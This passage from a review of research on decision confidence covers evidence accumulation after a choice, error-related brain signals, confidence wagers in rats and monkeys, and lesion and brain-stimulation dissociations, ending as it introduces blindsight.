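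Their model is a race between two running totals of evidence, one for each direction, and the first to reach a bound determines the choice. Confidence depends on how far behind the losing total is and on how long the decision took. Versions that used only one of these fitted far worse. The researchers fitted the model to the first choices, kept those settings fixed, and added four more for how long accumulation continues and how much evidence a change requires. The resulting model reproduced the main features of the changes of mind, but it predicts too much confidence when the motion is weakest.

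They then scored the first choice against the final confidence, as though people had answered first and rated themselves a moment later. In 18 of 19 comparisons, the final ratings separated right from wrong choices better than the initial ratings did, and 13 of the differences were statistically reliable. The extra information came from the next few hundred milliseconds of the same stream, though someone who saw only the later ratings might conclude that it came from a separate evaluator. An M-ratio above 1 is therefore a sign that information entered after the choice, but not necessarily that it came from a second-order evaluation.

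### A signal that rises again before an error report

Murphy, Robertson and colleagues (2015), in *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments*, studied mistakes made in haste. Their 28 participants saw a colour word every two seconds and pressed a button as fast as they could, unless the word repeated the previous one or matched the colour of its own lettering. About nine words in ten required a press, which made it hard to hold back, and participants pressed on 43% of the trials where they should not have. They reported 68% of their mistakes by pressing a second button.

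Meanwhile, electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG). One voltage, the centro-parietal positivity, rises while people gather evidence for a decision and reaches about the same height each time they respond. It rose a second time after errors that people went on to report, and faster when they reported the error sooner. It faded after correct presses and unreported errors. The median report came 560 milliseconds after the word had left the screen, so new visual input can't explain the second rise. The voltage already differed 120 milliseconds before the wrong press, depending on whether people would report the error or miss it.

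A second signal came from the middle of the frontal scalp. It was a slow rhythm of 2–7 cycles per second, called theta, which earlier research had linked to conflict between competing actions. Theta rose sharply around the time of errors that people then reported, but not around errors they did not report. People reported errors faster when theta was stronger, and theta began to predict the speed of their reports about 350 milliseconds before the centro-parietal voltage did. The rate at which the voltage climbed statistically accounted for part of the link between theta and report speed. Murphy and colleagues conclude that error detection uses signals generated inside the brain as well as leftover sensory evidence. They also argue that the voltage's second climb represents evidence of having been wrong, and so does not simply continue the first.

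The centro-parietal voltage rises whichever option the evidence favours. If the same process continued after the decision, the voltage should keep rising after correct presses, as more evidence confirms them, and dip after errors, as the accumulated total falls back towards zero. Murphy and colleagues saw the opposite. But a person watching for mistakes could count only the evidence against the press, from the same stream, which would change the form of the signal without requiring a new source.

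Reported errors were fast (a median response time of 457 milliseconds, against 511 for correct presses) and missed errors were slow (543), as one would expect if the reported errors were mostly slips and the missed ones mostly misreadings. This pattern fits both evidence that arrives late and the jittering criterion from the previous section.

Two of the study's claims need some caution. The claim that the voltage reaches a fixed height before an error report rests on finding no significant correlation between height and report time (p = 0.08), but the same group had found such a correlation in an earlier analysis of the same recordings with different filters. The role of theta is also unclear. Murphy and colleagues allow that it might boost processing generally, for example by prompting another look at the word in short-term memory, without itself being evidence of an error. The signals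 do not depend on having to report errors, however, since they also appeared in 12 other people during blocks with no instruction to monitor their mistakes.

In a commentary on both papers, *Changing our minds about changes of mind*, Fleming (2016) suggested that both explanations could be right. A quick, rough error signal in the frontal cortex might trigger further accumulation, drawing on both leftover sensory evidence and the error signal. He also pointed out that a difference between the two tasks could explain the disagreement. Murphy's participants reported errors they had already made, whereas van den Berg's could still adjust a movement in progress, and the frontal signal may matter more once the error has happened. He proposed testing this by recording EEG during the reaching task.

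### Showing people more evidence after they choose

In all these experiments, the late evidence was evidence the brain had not finished processing. Showing people more dots after the choice lets the experimenter control that evidence. Twenty-five people did a task of this kind, and 22 provided usable brain scans from a second session. They judged the direction of one burst of dots, saw a second burst moving the same way, and rated their first answer from 0 (certainly wrong) to 100 (certainly correct). The strength of the two bursts varied independently. People were paid as much for correctly being sure they were wrong as for correctly being sure they were right.

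A stronger second burst of moving dots raised confidence in correct answers and lowered it in wrong ones. In the scanner, people rated their answer as more likely wrong than right on 18.4% of trials after strong second bursts and on 14.8% after weak ones. Functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity, showed different roles for two regions. In the posterior medial frontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, activity rose with the strength of the second burst after errors and fell with it after correct answers. Activity there therefore tracked how strongly the new dots contradicted the answer, regardless of their direction, and had no detectable link with the evidence from the first burst. Further forward, activity in the lateral anterior prefrontal cortex tracked the final confidence rating and statistically accounted for part of the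 new evidence's effect on that rating.

*Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making* describes a similar division, in which an anterior medial region encodes confidence in the first decision and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, further back, supports changes of mind.

Is a region that tracks contradiction a separate evaluator? Not necessarily. Let E be the log-odds that the dots are moving right, given all the evidence so far, and let a be the answer (+1 for right, −1 for left). For a post-decisional observer with perfect memory, the log-odds that the answer is correct are

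$$\ln\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} = a \times E$$

Anyone who rates their confidence in an answer has to make this conversion somewhere, even with only one stream of evidence. The medial frontal activity could reflect the latest evidence in that stream, counted as positive if it supports the answer and negative if it goes against it. The scans locate a step that every account needs, but they are much too slow to show how it unfolds over a few hundred milliseconds.

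### Confident people and contrary evidence

A post-decisional observer corrects errors only if it gives later evidence its proper weight. Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, tested whether people do this, again with a second burst of dots that always moved the same way as the first. In their first study, with 28 people, they raised confidence without changing accuracy by having more dots move in the correct direction and more in the wrong one, which seems to make people surer. Average confidence rose by only about two percentage points, but people whose confidence rose more tended to show a larger drop in changes of mind (a correlation of −0.69).

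Confidence could reduce changes of mind in two ways. A confident person usually has more evidence already, so the running total starts closer to the bound for the original answer. This is reasonable, because the first burst should still count. Confidence could also bias the drift towards evidence that agrees with the answer, the confirmation bias described earlier. Rollwage and colleagues fitted ten versions of the drift diffusion model to the final decisions of 23 people in a second study. The best-fitting version included both effects, and the effect on drift was larger.

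The third study used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The researchers trained a classifier to predict left or right choices from 25 people's brain activity during the first burst, then applied it to the second. They used the slope of the classifier's output over time as a neural measure of drift. After confident choices, the slope was steeper when the new dots agreed with the answer and close to flat when they disagreed.

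Because both bursts moved the same way, the second supported every correct first choice and contradicted every error. If someone has a passing bias towards "left" that lasts through both bursts, they will tend to make a confident error when the dots move right and then respond weakly to the second burst, even if their confidence didn't cause the weak response. This is less of a problem for the first study because the experimenters changed confidence themselves, though its main result is a correlation across 28 people.

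If the bias is real, more processing after a choice helps least with confident errors, the ones a user would most want to catch. The bias also conflicts with the ideal post-decisional account, in which a choice does not affect how much the next piece of evidence counts. Rollwage and colleagues note that the bias was harmful in their task because the new evidence was always helpful. Discounting new evidence might be sensible where it is often misleading.

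### Recordings from inside the brain

Scalp recordings blur together activity from many regions. Goueytes, Stockart and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, studied 24 patients who had electrodes inside their brains as part of their epilepsy care. The patients judged moving dots, answered by moving a mouse and then rated their confidence. The start of the movement marked the decision, and a change of course marked a change of mind. The patients' confidence was only weakly informative, with an AUROC of 0.59.

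The researchers fitted race models to 15 of the patients. For 13 of them, a model in which evidence kept accumulating after the decision fit better than one in which it stopped at the decision. On average, the best-fitting model read out confidence 0.3 seconds after the decision, and patients with a later readout had higher AUROCs, as the post-decisional account predicts.

Of 102 recording channels that responded to the dots, 41 showed activity that climbed faster when decisions came sooner. In two regions, activity was related to both this climb and confidence. These relationships peaked before the decision in the pre-supplementary motor area, a part of the medial frontal cortex that helps to prepare actions. They peaked after the decision in the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. Activity in both regions was also related to changes of mind.

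The evidence for this apparent handover from one process to another is thin. The regional comparison rests on 7 climbing channels in the pre-supplementary motor area and 11 in the insula, and it mainly uses correct trials because few channels distinguished errors. The dots also stayed on the screen while the patients moved the mouse, so late activity in the insula could reflect evidence that was still coming in. A single process might appear in different regions at different times.

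### Does confidence have its own accumulator?

Experimenters can also model both possibilities and test which model reproduces the recordings. One such comparison used data from 14 people, who each completed 2,160 trials while their EEG was recorded. They judged moving dots and then rated their confidence while the dots kept moving. They had either 0.7 or 3 seconds to give the rating. The shorter deadline lowered the AUROC but not average confidence. Even with 3 seconds available, people took only 0.38 seconds on average to give a rating.

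Models in which people give a rating when the accumulated total reaches a confidence bound fitted clearly better than models in which they give it after a set time. The confidence bounds moved closer as time passed, which explains why slower ratings tended to be less certain. Behaviour alone did not clearly show whether the rating came from the original accumulator or a separate one, because the two versions fitted almost equally well, with a slight advantage for the separate accumulator.

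The EEG data fit the single-accumulator model better than the one with a separate accumulator for the rating. Centro-parietal voltage was already higher several hundred milliseconds before the first response on trials that people later rated with more certainty. The single-accumulator model reproduced this because its bounds for the first choice also fell over time, so quicker choices were made with more evidence and received higher confidence ratings. With a fixed bound, the accumulated evidence would be the same for every choice, as in the earlier drift diffusion example. The separate accumulator hardly showed the effect because it started afresh.

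The result is not conclusive. The voltage was larger under time pressure, whereas both models predicted the reverse, and the separate accumulator accounted better for some differences that preceded changes of mind. The separate accumulator was also a rather extreme version of a second evaluation, since it carried over nothing from the evidence total at the time of the choice. Fleming and Daw's rater can share much of its noise with the actor, and would then also show early signs of confidence.

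Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, observed changes of mind in a motion task although no new evidence followed the first decision. Most came after slow first responses, which led the researchers to propose a distinct mechanism. Resulaj's account does not predict this pattern, because it associates changes with haste. Falling bounds might help explain it: if slow choices rest on little evidence, a little internal noise could reverse them.

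### Two mechanisms, identical recordings

These findings make a purely first-order account hard to defend for speeded tasks, because information that arrives after the choice changes both answers and confidence. The recordings also show that some signals that predict the choice predict confidence. That alone does not prove a shared process, since strong motion makes people both faster and more confident, and any two systems responding to the same dots would vary together.

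Holding difficulty constant does not remove the problem. In the earlier example of two equally noisy samples, their average has a standard deviation of 0.71 and a correlation of 0.71 with the evidence behind the choice. A separate rater's own impression could have the same standard deviation and correlation. The signals in the two systems would then follow identical distributions, so recordings from either would show the same relationships with the dots, the answer and the confidence rating. Timing doesn't distinguish them either, because a separate rater can also work after the choice.

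Disturbing the evidence behind the choice makes the two systems report different confidence. Suppose the dots move right and both samples equal 1, so that either system has log-odds of 4 in favour of "right". A disturbance then lowers the evidence behind the choice from 1 to −0.5, and the answer comes out as "left". In the continued stream, the disturbed value stays in the total, which falls to 0.5. The log-odds for "right" fall to 1, and confidence in "left" is 0.27. The disturbance doesn't change the separate rater's evidence. If the rater has no information about the disturbance, its log-odds remain at 4 and its confidence in "left" is 0.02. Both systems therefore rate the answer as probably wrong, but the separate rater gives it a much lower probability of being right. Brain stimulation and brain damage can cause this kind of disturbance in people, and patching can cause it in a language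 model.

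## Experiments on animals that can wait or decline

Rats and monkeys cannot rate their confidence on a scale, so experimenters infer it from their behaviour. One method is to delay the reward for a correct choice and measure how long the animal waits. Another is to offer a small, certain reward that the animal can take instead of betting on its own judgement. Researchers use animals because they can record single neurons and temporarily silence a chosen brain region. Silencing a region can help distinguish between explanations that fit the same recordings.

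### Waiting as a wager

Adam Kepecs, Zachary Mainen and colleagues (2008) trained rats to sniff a mixture of two odours and go left or right depending on which was stronger. The choice was harder when the mixture was closer to half and half. Rats received a reward after a delay if they chose correctly and nothing if they chose wrongly. In a second version of the task, the researchers lengthened the delay and let the rats give up and start a new trial. The rats gave up more often on uncertain trials. Medical Xpress' *Study shows that laboratory rats calculate confidence to make decisions* (2008) compares the rat to a driver who has turned at a crossroads, still sees no restaurant and has to decide whether to go back.

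In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) measured how long ten rats would wait for a reward, rather than only whether they gave up. Rewards for correct choices came after 0.5 to 8 seconds, usually early in that range. The researchers withheld the reward on a small share of correct trials to measure how long a rat would wait when it was right.

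A confident rat should wait longer, and Lak and colleagues worked out by how much. If the rat was wrong, no reward will ever come, so each second without one makes an error more likely. Let C be the rat's confidence when it starts to wait, and let τ be the average delay of a reward (ignoring the half-second minimum and the eight-second maximum). After waiting for a time t, the rat should believe it was right with probability

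$$p(t) = \frac{C\,e^{-t/\tau}}{1-C+C\,e^{-t/\tau}}$$

The rat can expect p(t)/τ rewards per second if it stays. It should leave when this falls to k, the rate it could earn by moving on to other trials. Solving for the waiting time gives

$$WT = \tau\left[\ln\frac{C}{1-C} + \ln\frac{1-k\tau}{k\tau}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the log-odds of being right, the same quantity that the formal models use, and an ideal rat's waiting time rises linearly with it. In the experiment τ was 1.5 seconds, so each doubling of the odds adds about a second to the wait. If the rat leaves once its belief has dropped to 20%, it should wait 2.7 seconds when its initial confidence is 60% and 5.4 seconds when it is 90%.

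The real rats behaved much like this. Their accuracy was close to chance when they left early and nearly perfect when they waited longest. Lak and colleagues estimated each rat's sensory noise from its accuracy, then adjusted k to match its overall spread of waiting times. With those settings, the model also predicted how waiting time would depend on the mixture and on whether the choice was right.

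### Why easy errors come with low confidence

While the rats waited, Kepecs and colleagues recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps to predict rewards. *Neural representation of behavioral outcomes in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Mainen and Kepecs, 2009) reports that about a third of the neurons fired as a model of confidence predicted. Some fired more when the rat should have been uncertain, and others fired less. As the mixtures got easier, the confidence inferred from this activity rose when the rat had chosen correctly and fell when it had chosen wrongly. This is the X-pattern described earlier under formal models, which many researchers treat as the statistical signature of confidence. The rats' behaviour also followed this pattern. *Choice difficulty and confidence in the brain* notes that after a wrong choice, they were more likely to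 give up waiting if the mixture had been easy.

To see how the pattern arises in the odour task, suppose a session uses mixtures containing 35%, 45%, 55% and 65% of odour A, equally often. Noise shifts the rat's impression of the percentage by −20, −10, 0, 10 or 20 points, with chances of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 in 16 respectively. The rat answers "A" if its impression is above 50%.

The rat is wrong on the hard 55% mixture if its impression is 45 or 35, but on the easy 65% mixture only if its impression is 45, because no shift is large enough to take it lower. The rat's confidence depends on how often each impression is misleading. Odour B is stronger in 10 of every 15 trials that give an impression of 45, so the rat's confidence in "B" should be 0.67. For an impression of 35, B is stronger in 10 of every 11 trials, so its confidence should be 0.91. The rat therefore makes all its errors on the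 easy mixture with a confidence of 0.67, but some of its errors on the hard mixture with a confidence of 0.91.

| | Hard mixture (55% A) | Easy mixture (65% A) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices that are wrong | 31% | 6% |
| Average confidence when right | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Average confidence when wrong | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The rat in the example is a first-order observer. Kepecs likewise concluded from the recordings that estimating confidence is no more complex than making the choice. Yeung and Summerfield explain that Kepecs and colleagues modelled the neurons' firing as the difference between two racing totals of evidence at the moment of decision, carried over into the waiting period. The account is therefore not post-decisional, even though the neurons fired after the choice.

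Orbitofrontal neurons also respond to expected rewards, and in this task the rat's chance of a reward is the same as its chance of having been right. Mainen and Kepecs accept this and treat confidence as one way of predicting an outcome. They add that what the rat could have learned from past outcomes did not explain the firing. *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence* reports that single orbitofrontal neurons encode confidence in judgements of both odours and sounds, so the signal is not specific to smell.

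### Monkeys and the sure bet

In *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, Kiani and Shadlen (2009) let monkeys decline to report their decision. Two monkeys watched moving dots for 100 to 900 milliseconds, remembered the direction through a delay, and then looked at one of two targets to report it. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared during the delay, at least half a second after the dots had vanished. Looking at it earned a guaranteed reward about 80% as large as the one for a correct answer. Because the monkeys didn't know in advance whether this sure bet would appear, they had to judge the direction on every trial.

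The animals took the sure bet more often when the motion was weak or brief. At almost every motion strength and duration, they were more accurate when they turned down the sure bet than on trials where it was not offered. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* reports the same behaviour in a later experiment with two monkeys.

Kiani and Shadlen recorded 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the parietal cortex involved in planning eye movements. Each neuron fired strongly when the monkey was going to choose the target in the neuron's patch of the visual field and weakly when the monkey was going to choose the opposite target. On trials where the monkey later declined, firing just before the sure bet appeared was between these two levels. It differed from each by about a fifth of the neuron's firing rate before the dots appeared.

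Firing on declined trials varied significantly less from trial to trial than it would have if the monkey had fully committed to one side or the other each time, with strong and weak trials averaging out to the middle. Another 19 recordings came from neurons whose patch contained the sure-bet target. These neurons carried no information about whether the monkey would decline until that target appeared, so the monkey had probably not been weighing three options from the start.

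Kiani and Shadlen explained both choices with a drift diffusion model in which the monkey declines when the accumulated evidence, given the time it took to gather, makes a correct answer too unlikely. They fitted the model's three parameters to the monkeys' accuracy on trials without a sure bet and to how often the monkeys took the bet. The model then predicted accuracy on trials where the monkeys turned the bet down (R² = 0.95). The same neurons seemed to carry the choice and the confidence, consistent with the first-order account. But Yeung and Summerfield point out that firing during the delay predicted declining independently of how fast the firing had built up while the dots were moving, so some of the relevant processing may have happened after the evidence ended.

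More recently, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, recorded populations of these neurons without relying on a bet. The monkeys answered as soon as they were ready. Shortly before the answer, the neurons favouring one of the targets carried information about whether the choice was correct.

### Could the animals just be avoiding hard problems?

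The main objection to this evidence comes from research on learning. A rat that rarely earns a reward for near-even mixtures could learn to give up whenever it smells one, and a monkey could learn to take the sure bet whenever motion is faint. Such an animal would be responding to the stimulus without monitoring its own state. The objection is hard to dismiss because these animals go through long training in which they learn from rewards exactly when declining is the better choice.

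Holding the stimulus constant can test whether an animal declines because of its impression on that trial or because it recognises a hard stimulus. In the odour example, a rat facing the 55% mixture is right 69% of the time. If it declines whenever its impression is within 10 points of the boundary, it is right on 83% of the trials it keeps. If it declines because it recognises a hard mixture, whatever its impression on that trial, its accuracy stays at 69%. Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys improved even on trials that replayed identical dots, so they must have been using something internal that varied between trials. The rats' behaviour also counts against simple avoidance, which predicts longer waits on easy mixtures whether or not the choice was right. After errors, the rats waited less on easy mixtures than on hard ones.

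An animal's behavior in these tasks could also depend on its attention or motivation, not only on the quality of the evidence. Lak and colleagues object that monkeys in opt-out tasks may decline when either is low, which is difficult to check because a declined trial contains no answer. Lapses alone would not make the monkeys decline more often when motion is weak, but lapses combined with a learned avoidance of weak motion might. Lak and colleagues prefer the waiting task because it yields a choice and a wager on the same trial, but lapses could affect that task too. Most errors on easy mixtures could be lapses, and if inattentive rats are also impatient, they would wait only briefly after those errors for that reason.

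A second design makes the animal decide whether to take a test before seeing it. Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, showed two monkeys a picture and, after a delay, let them choose between a memory test and a smaller reward. The test options appeared only after this choice, so they couldn't have influenced it. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take, and they declined more often when Hampton had shown no picture at all. They might still have learned to decline when nothing came to mind, but that would involve responding to the state of their own memory.

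The third approach is to change the task. Kornell, Son and Terrace (2007) trained two monkeys to place high or low bets on their perceptual judgements and then gave them a memory task. The monkeys' bets on the memory task matched their accuracy without further training. Associations with particular stimuli can't explain this, but a cue that goes with difficulty in every task, such as the monkey's own hesitation before answering, could. Rats also appear able to judge their confidence in more than odour decisions, since Joo, Liang and colleagues (2021) had them report confidence in a memory on each trial.

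Together these designs make it very unlikely that the animals merely react to difficult stimuli. The animals could still have learned to associate an internal signal with the outcome, as Kiani and Shadlen suggest for their own monkeys. In their view, a monkey could learn by trial and error that intermediate firing in its parietal cortex tends to precede a missed reward, a low-level explanation that needs no metacognition. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* makes this explanation more plausible with an artificial network trained by reward to judge a pattern's orientation or opt out. The network's units came to respond much like the parietal neurons. Whether such an association counts as self-monitoring depends partly on how the term is defined. Unlike avoiding hard stimuli, it uses information about the animal's own evidence. The same distinction matters when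 researchers offer language models a chance to decline.

### Is the signature pattern diagnostic?

Researchers often use the folded X-pattern to test whether a neuron or a behaviour reflects confidence. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, showed that this test can fail because the pattern depends on what the observer knows about difficulty. If the observer has enough evidence about how discriminable the stimulus is, confidence should rise with discriminability after errors as well as after correct choices.

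The same thing happens in the odour example if a light tells the rat whether the mixture is hard (45% or 55%) or easy (35% or 65%). On an easy trial, an impression of 45 is now right four times out of five, because only the two easy mixtures could have produced it. Average confidence in errors rises from 0.64 for hard mixtures to 0.80 for easy ones, whereas without the light it fell. This rat has more information than the first one and its confidence is just as well calibrated, but anyone who required the signature pattern would conclude that its waiting times did not reflect confidence.

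We can also learn little from the pattern about how confidence arises, because all three accounts that Fleming and Daw compared predict it. In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, people's confidence in correct answers rose from 3.39 to 3.66 as the task became easier, while their confidence in errors fell from 2.74 to 2.68. All seven rules the researchers tried for computing confidence from a network's outputs reproduced both changes. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* found a weaker pattern in GPT-4 that varied with the question format. The speed of an eye movement can also follow this pattern. *Saccade metrics reflect decision-making dynamics during urgent choices* found that the peak speed of three subjects' eye movements had three of the statistical properties expected of confidence, but that speed may simply reflect how strongly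 the evidence favoured the target.

A rule based on the stimulus alone can't distinguish right from wrong choices about the same stimulus, so the signature is good evidence against such a rule. But the signature is poor evidence for a separate evaluator, and its absence doesn't show that an animal lacks confidence.

### Silencing a region

If one brain region turns evidence into a wager, silencing it should impair the wager but not the choice. Lak and colleagues tested this by injecting muscimol, a drug that suppresses neural activity, into the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides of the brain. They implanted tubes in nine rats and based the main analysis on the four whose tubes were all correctly placed.

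In those four rats, neither the accuracy of odour choices (p > 0.60 across rats) nor the average waiting time changed detectably, although one rat's waiting time differed from the rest. But the rats waited less after correct choices and longer after errors than usual, so waiting time became a worse guide to accuracy. An index based on the AUROC for waiting times fell in all four. In this report's terms, metacognitive sensitivity dropped while average confidence stayed about the same. Rats with misplaced tubes served as controls. Three had tubes too far to the side and showed no effect on choices or waiting. Two had tubes that also reached the piriform cortex, which processes smell, and they became less accurate.

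An experiment on four rats can't establish that accuracy was completely unaffected, but the change in waiting is hard to attribute to impatience, which would have shortened all waits. A better alternative explanation is that the rats had trouble adjusting the timing of their behaviour. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent timing under ambiguity* reports that silencing this region in eight mice stopped their response times from shifting with the probability of a sound. A rat might likewise remain uncertain about its choice but fail to shorten its wait accordingly.

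Stolyarova, Rakhshan and colleagues (2019), in *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*, found that suppressing the amygdala shortened waits overall in rats that judged visual patterns. Suppressing the anterior cingulate cortex, in the medial frontal lobe, instead made waits insensitive to features of the stimulus that normally affect confidence. Only the second effect resembles a loss of metacognitive sensitivity.

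In monkeys, Komura and colleagues (2013) studied the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus connected to much of the visual cortex (summarised in *Cerebral hierarchies*). About 30% of the neurons fired more when the monkeys behaved as if they were certain, and lower firing predicted opting out even when the stimuli were equally clear. Silencing the pulvinar with muscimol made the monkeys opt out more often without impairing their performance on the task. This is weaker evidence than the rat result because only the overall rate of opting out changed, and Lak and colleagues point out that reduced attention or less willingness to take risks would have the same effect. In *Dorsal pulvinar inactivation leads to spatial selection bias without perceptual deficit*, silencing the pulvinar on one side made two monkeys avoid targets on the opposite side, while d' and accuracy hardly changed. The pulvinar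 may therefore influence which action a monkey selects more than how sure it is.

*Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates* (Miyamoto et al., 2017) comes closest to ruling out such general effects. Monkeys saw a series of pictures, judged whether a test picture had been among them, and then placed a high or low bet on their answer. Brain scans linked bets about pictures from early in the series to one prefrontal area (area 9) and bets about recent pictures to another (area 6). Silencing either area made bets less accurate only for the kind of memory linked to it, and left recognition intact. A monkey that had become inattentive or averse to risk should have bet badly on both kinds.

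None of these experiments shows that the silenced region computes confidence. Lak and colleagues think that choice and confidence probably arise together in regions that handle the perceptual decision, and that the orbitofrontal cortex receives the result and uses it to predict rewards. Silencing it would then block this use of confidence without changing the confidence itself. A first-order system with a separate readout would show the same impairment as a second-order evaluator. The same problem arises with human patients whose confidence judgments are impaired but whose task performance is not.

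## Cases where confidence and performance come apart

In a dissociation, damage, stimulation or an unusual stimulus changes one ability but not another. For example, a patient may judge pictures as well as anyone else but no longer be able to tell which judgements were right. This suggests, but does not prove, that the brain uses one process to judge pictures and another to evaluate the judgements, and that the damage affected only the second.

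But damage to a single process can also impair one task and spare another, if the impaired task demands more of that process. Suppose that giving an answer takes 50 units of some shared resource, such as attention, and rating the answer takes 80. An injury that leaves 70 units impairs the ratings and spares the answers. No injury to that resource can do the reverse, because anyone with enough left for the ratings also has enough for the answers. To rule out this explanation, psychologists look for a double dissociation, in which one patient loses one ability but keeps the other, and a second patient shows the reverse.

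### Insight into seeing and insight into remembering

Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, tested patients with damage at the very front of the brain, patients with damage to the temporal lobe, and healthy people. In the perception task, dots appeared in two circles for 0.7 seconds, and people chose the circle with more dots. In the memory task, they studied 50 words at a time, then picked the studied word from each of a series of pairs. They made 200 judgements in each task and rated their confidence in every one.

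| | Anterior prefrontal damage (7 people) | Temporal lobe damage (11) | Healthy (19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, perception | 65.9% | 65.6% | 64.6% |
| Average difference in dots | 3.70 | 3.89 | 3.48 |
| Average confidence, perception (1 to 6) | 3.91 | 3.83 | 4.15 |
| M-ratio, perception | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| M-ratio, memory | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The program adjusted the difference in dots to keep everyone's accuracy similar, so equal accuracy alone doesn't show that the groups saw the dots equally well. But the prefrontal patients didn't need a reliably larger difference than the other groups, so they saw the dots about as well. They were also about as confident on average, but their confidence was less closely related to their accuracy on individual trials. This impairment was smaller than their M-ratio of 0.46 might suggest. At this accuracy, that ratio corresponds to an AUROC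 of about 0.56, compared with 0.61 for the healthy group. The task was so hard that even healthy people could barely tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

Their insight into memory was intact, and the difference between the two tasks was statistically reliable (p = 0.01). As Fleming and colleagues acknowledge, this is still a single dissociation, because neither patient group showed the reverse pattern. If rating a perception is harder than rating a memory, damage to one shared system would give the same result. The tasks also used different stimuli, words in one and dots in the other. With only seven patients, whose damage extended into neighbouring areas, the study can't show exactly which tissue matters.

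In earlier studies, temporal lobe patients had trouble remembering but could still monitor how well they remembered. Together, the two groups of patients suggest that performance and insight can each fail without the other, though the evidence for failed insight comes from perception and the evidence for failed performance comes from memory. The prefrontal cortex helps evaluate memory as well as perception. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019) found in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* that monkeys need part of it to judge their own memories.

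### A disputed effect of magnetic stimulation

Magnetic stimulation can disturb a brain region briefly in healthy people, which avoids the reorganisation that may follow permanent brain damage. Rounis and colleagues (2010) used theta-burst stimulation, a rapid series of pulses that can suppress the cortex underneath for up to 20 minutes. They applied it to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of both frontal lobes. Twenty people saw a square and a diamond flash up side by side for 33 milliseconds, reported which was on the left, and rated what they had seen as clear or unclear. The program adjusted the contrast to hold accuracy near 75%. Compared with sham stimulation, the real pulses lowered meta-d' by about 0.4 relative to d'.

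Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, failed in two experiments to reproduce the effect that Rounis and colleagues reported. They recruited 90 people for the first experiment, divided them into five groups and analysed 53. In the comparison closest to the original, 12 people received prefrontal pulses and 12 received pulses at the top of the head. The groups differed by 0.06, in the opposite direction to the original effect (p = 0.41). In the second experiment, they analysed 17 of 27 people. After prefrontal pulses, three of the 17 got worse by at least 0.4, but four got better by at least as much, and six of these seven also changed markedly after the control pulses. The measure evidently fluctuates within one person by as much as the original effect.

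Since then, researchers have mostly argued about which participants to exclude. Meta-d' depends on z, the function that turns proportions into standard deviations, and z becomes steep near 0 and 1. Going from 50% to 51% changes z by 0.03, whereas going from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.27. So if someone rates nearly everything "clear", changing a few answers can change their score a lot. Bor and colleagues excluded anyone with a hit rate or false-alarm rate below 5% or above 95%, a rule that would remove 13 of the 20 participants in the original study. When they put such people back into their own first experiment, they found a significant difference (p = 0.037), but more because the control group improved than because the prefrontal group got worse.

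Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters (2018) replied that including such people produced no extra false positives in their simulations, so excluding them only made a real effect harder to find. In their analysis, the full data supported the original result. In *Response to Ruby et al*, Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018) argued that scores should be excluded if they no longer measure metacognition, whatever the error rates. They also reported that two other methods of estimating meta-d' showed no effect with everyone included (p = 0.66 and p = 0.65). This seems to me the most damaging point, because a real effect shouldn't depend so much on the method of estimation.

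However, the replication was itself weak evidence. Judging by the spread of its scores, an experiment with 12 people per group would fail to detect a true drop of 0.4 more than half the time.

Later experiments have not settled the matter. Martin, Lane and Hsu (2022), in *DLPFC-PPC-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness*, registered their plan in advance and analysed 21 of the 33 people who finished. Prefrontal pulses had no detectable effect in the original task, but they lowered metacognitive efficiency when the shapes were illusory, with edges that the brain fills in between notched discs. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces* reports that such pulses impaired insight into judgements of a face's orientation but not of its emotion. The region may matter only for some kinds of judgement. But researchers who test several tasks and sites will sometimes find an effect in one of them by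 chance, and nobody predicted this pattern from the 2010 result.

Shekhar and Rahnev (2018) delivered the pulses while people were forming their confidence, in an experiment described in *Distinguishing the Role of Dorsolateral and Anterior PFC in Visual Metacognition* (Shekhar, 2021). Eighteen people judged the tilt of a striped patch and rated their confidence with the same key press. Three pulses arrived between 250 and 450 milliseconds after each patch appeared. Pulses to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex lowered average confidence but had no detectable effect on metacognitive sensitivity. Pulses to the anterior prefrontal cortex, further forward, did not change average confidence but raised the M-ratio, though only in the second half of each block. If both results hold up, they form a double dissociation between how sure people are and how well their confidence separates right answers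 from wrong ones.

 

### Blindsight and betting

Damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of cortex to receive signals from the eyes, can leave people blind in part of their visual field. Some of them can still locate a light there or report which way a bar is moving, while insisting that they see nothing and are only guessing. This condition, called blindsight, looks like an extreme dissociation between accuracy, which is well above chance, and confidence, which is almost absent.

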